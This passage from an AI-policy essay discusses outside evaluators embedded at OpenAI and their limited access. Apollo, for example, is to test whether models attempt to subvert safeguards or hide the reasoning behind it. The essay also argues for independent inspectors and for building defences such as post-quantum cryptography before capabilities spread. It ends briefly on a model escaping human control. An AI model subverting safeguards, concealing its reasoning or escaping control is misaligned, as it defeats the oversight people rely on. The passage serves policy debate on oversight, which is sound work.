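All the proposals except a limit on computing depend on information that companies hold. The four organisations now working inside OpenAI can see some of it, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's assignment resembles a safety case. According to thezvi, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

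METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce has six weeks to assess how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. These assignments deal with how models behave and how good the evidence is, two things that capability thresholds mostly leave out.

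None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. They have no access to the company's Slack and face limits on whom they can talk to, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three former OpenAI safety researchers think this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even after Altman had promised them employee-like access.

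OpenAI replies that it must balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the field has not yet agreed on rules for such assessments. This is a fair defence of a first trial, but it would be a poor reason to keep the same limits for years, because a company that chooses the questions can keep evaluators busy on the ones it expects to answer well.

Other industries deal with this by giving inspection powers to people the company doesn't choose. The proposal for an AI hazard scale would place independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body for early 2027. It could agree on what evaluators should see, but the companies would still set the rules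 for their own inspection.

### Defences before a capability spreads

Because a company's safeguards cover only its own models, the systems that could be attacked need some protection too. For example, the American government has joined eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to resist quantum computers. In *AI #197*, thezvi connects the appeal to recent advances in cryptography and warns that AI will break things in ways nobody was considering.

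Capability tests come too late for defensive work that takes years. If replacing a country's encryption takes three years, and freely available models are again eight months behind the best private ones, the country has to start 28 months before any company's test detects the dangerous ability.

Work on defences that take a long time to build therefore has to start from a forecast, or from a judgement that they are worth having anyway. Better encryption, faster software repairs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA all reduce harm from people as well as from AI, so the money isn't wasted if the forecast is wrong. The difficulty is usually deciding who pays, because an AI company bears little of the cost when a hospital is hacked, and the hospital may not know what threats to expect. A plan could help with both problems by committing the company to share its forecasts early and to fund particular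 defences by particular dates. OpenAI's general promise to contribute does neither.

Readiness helps much less against a model that escapes human control. Well-defended networks would give it fewer places to run and fewer systems to take over, but a capable enough model could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them.
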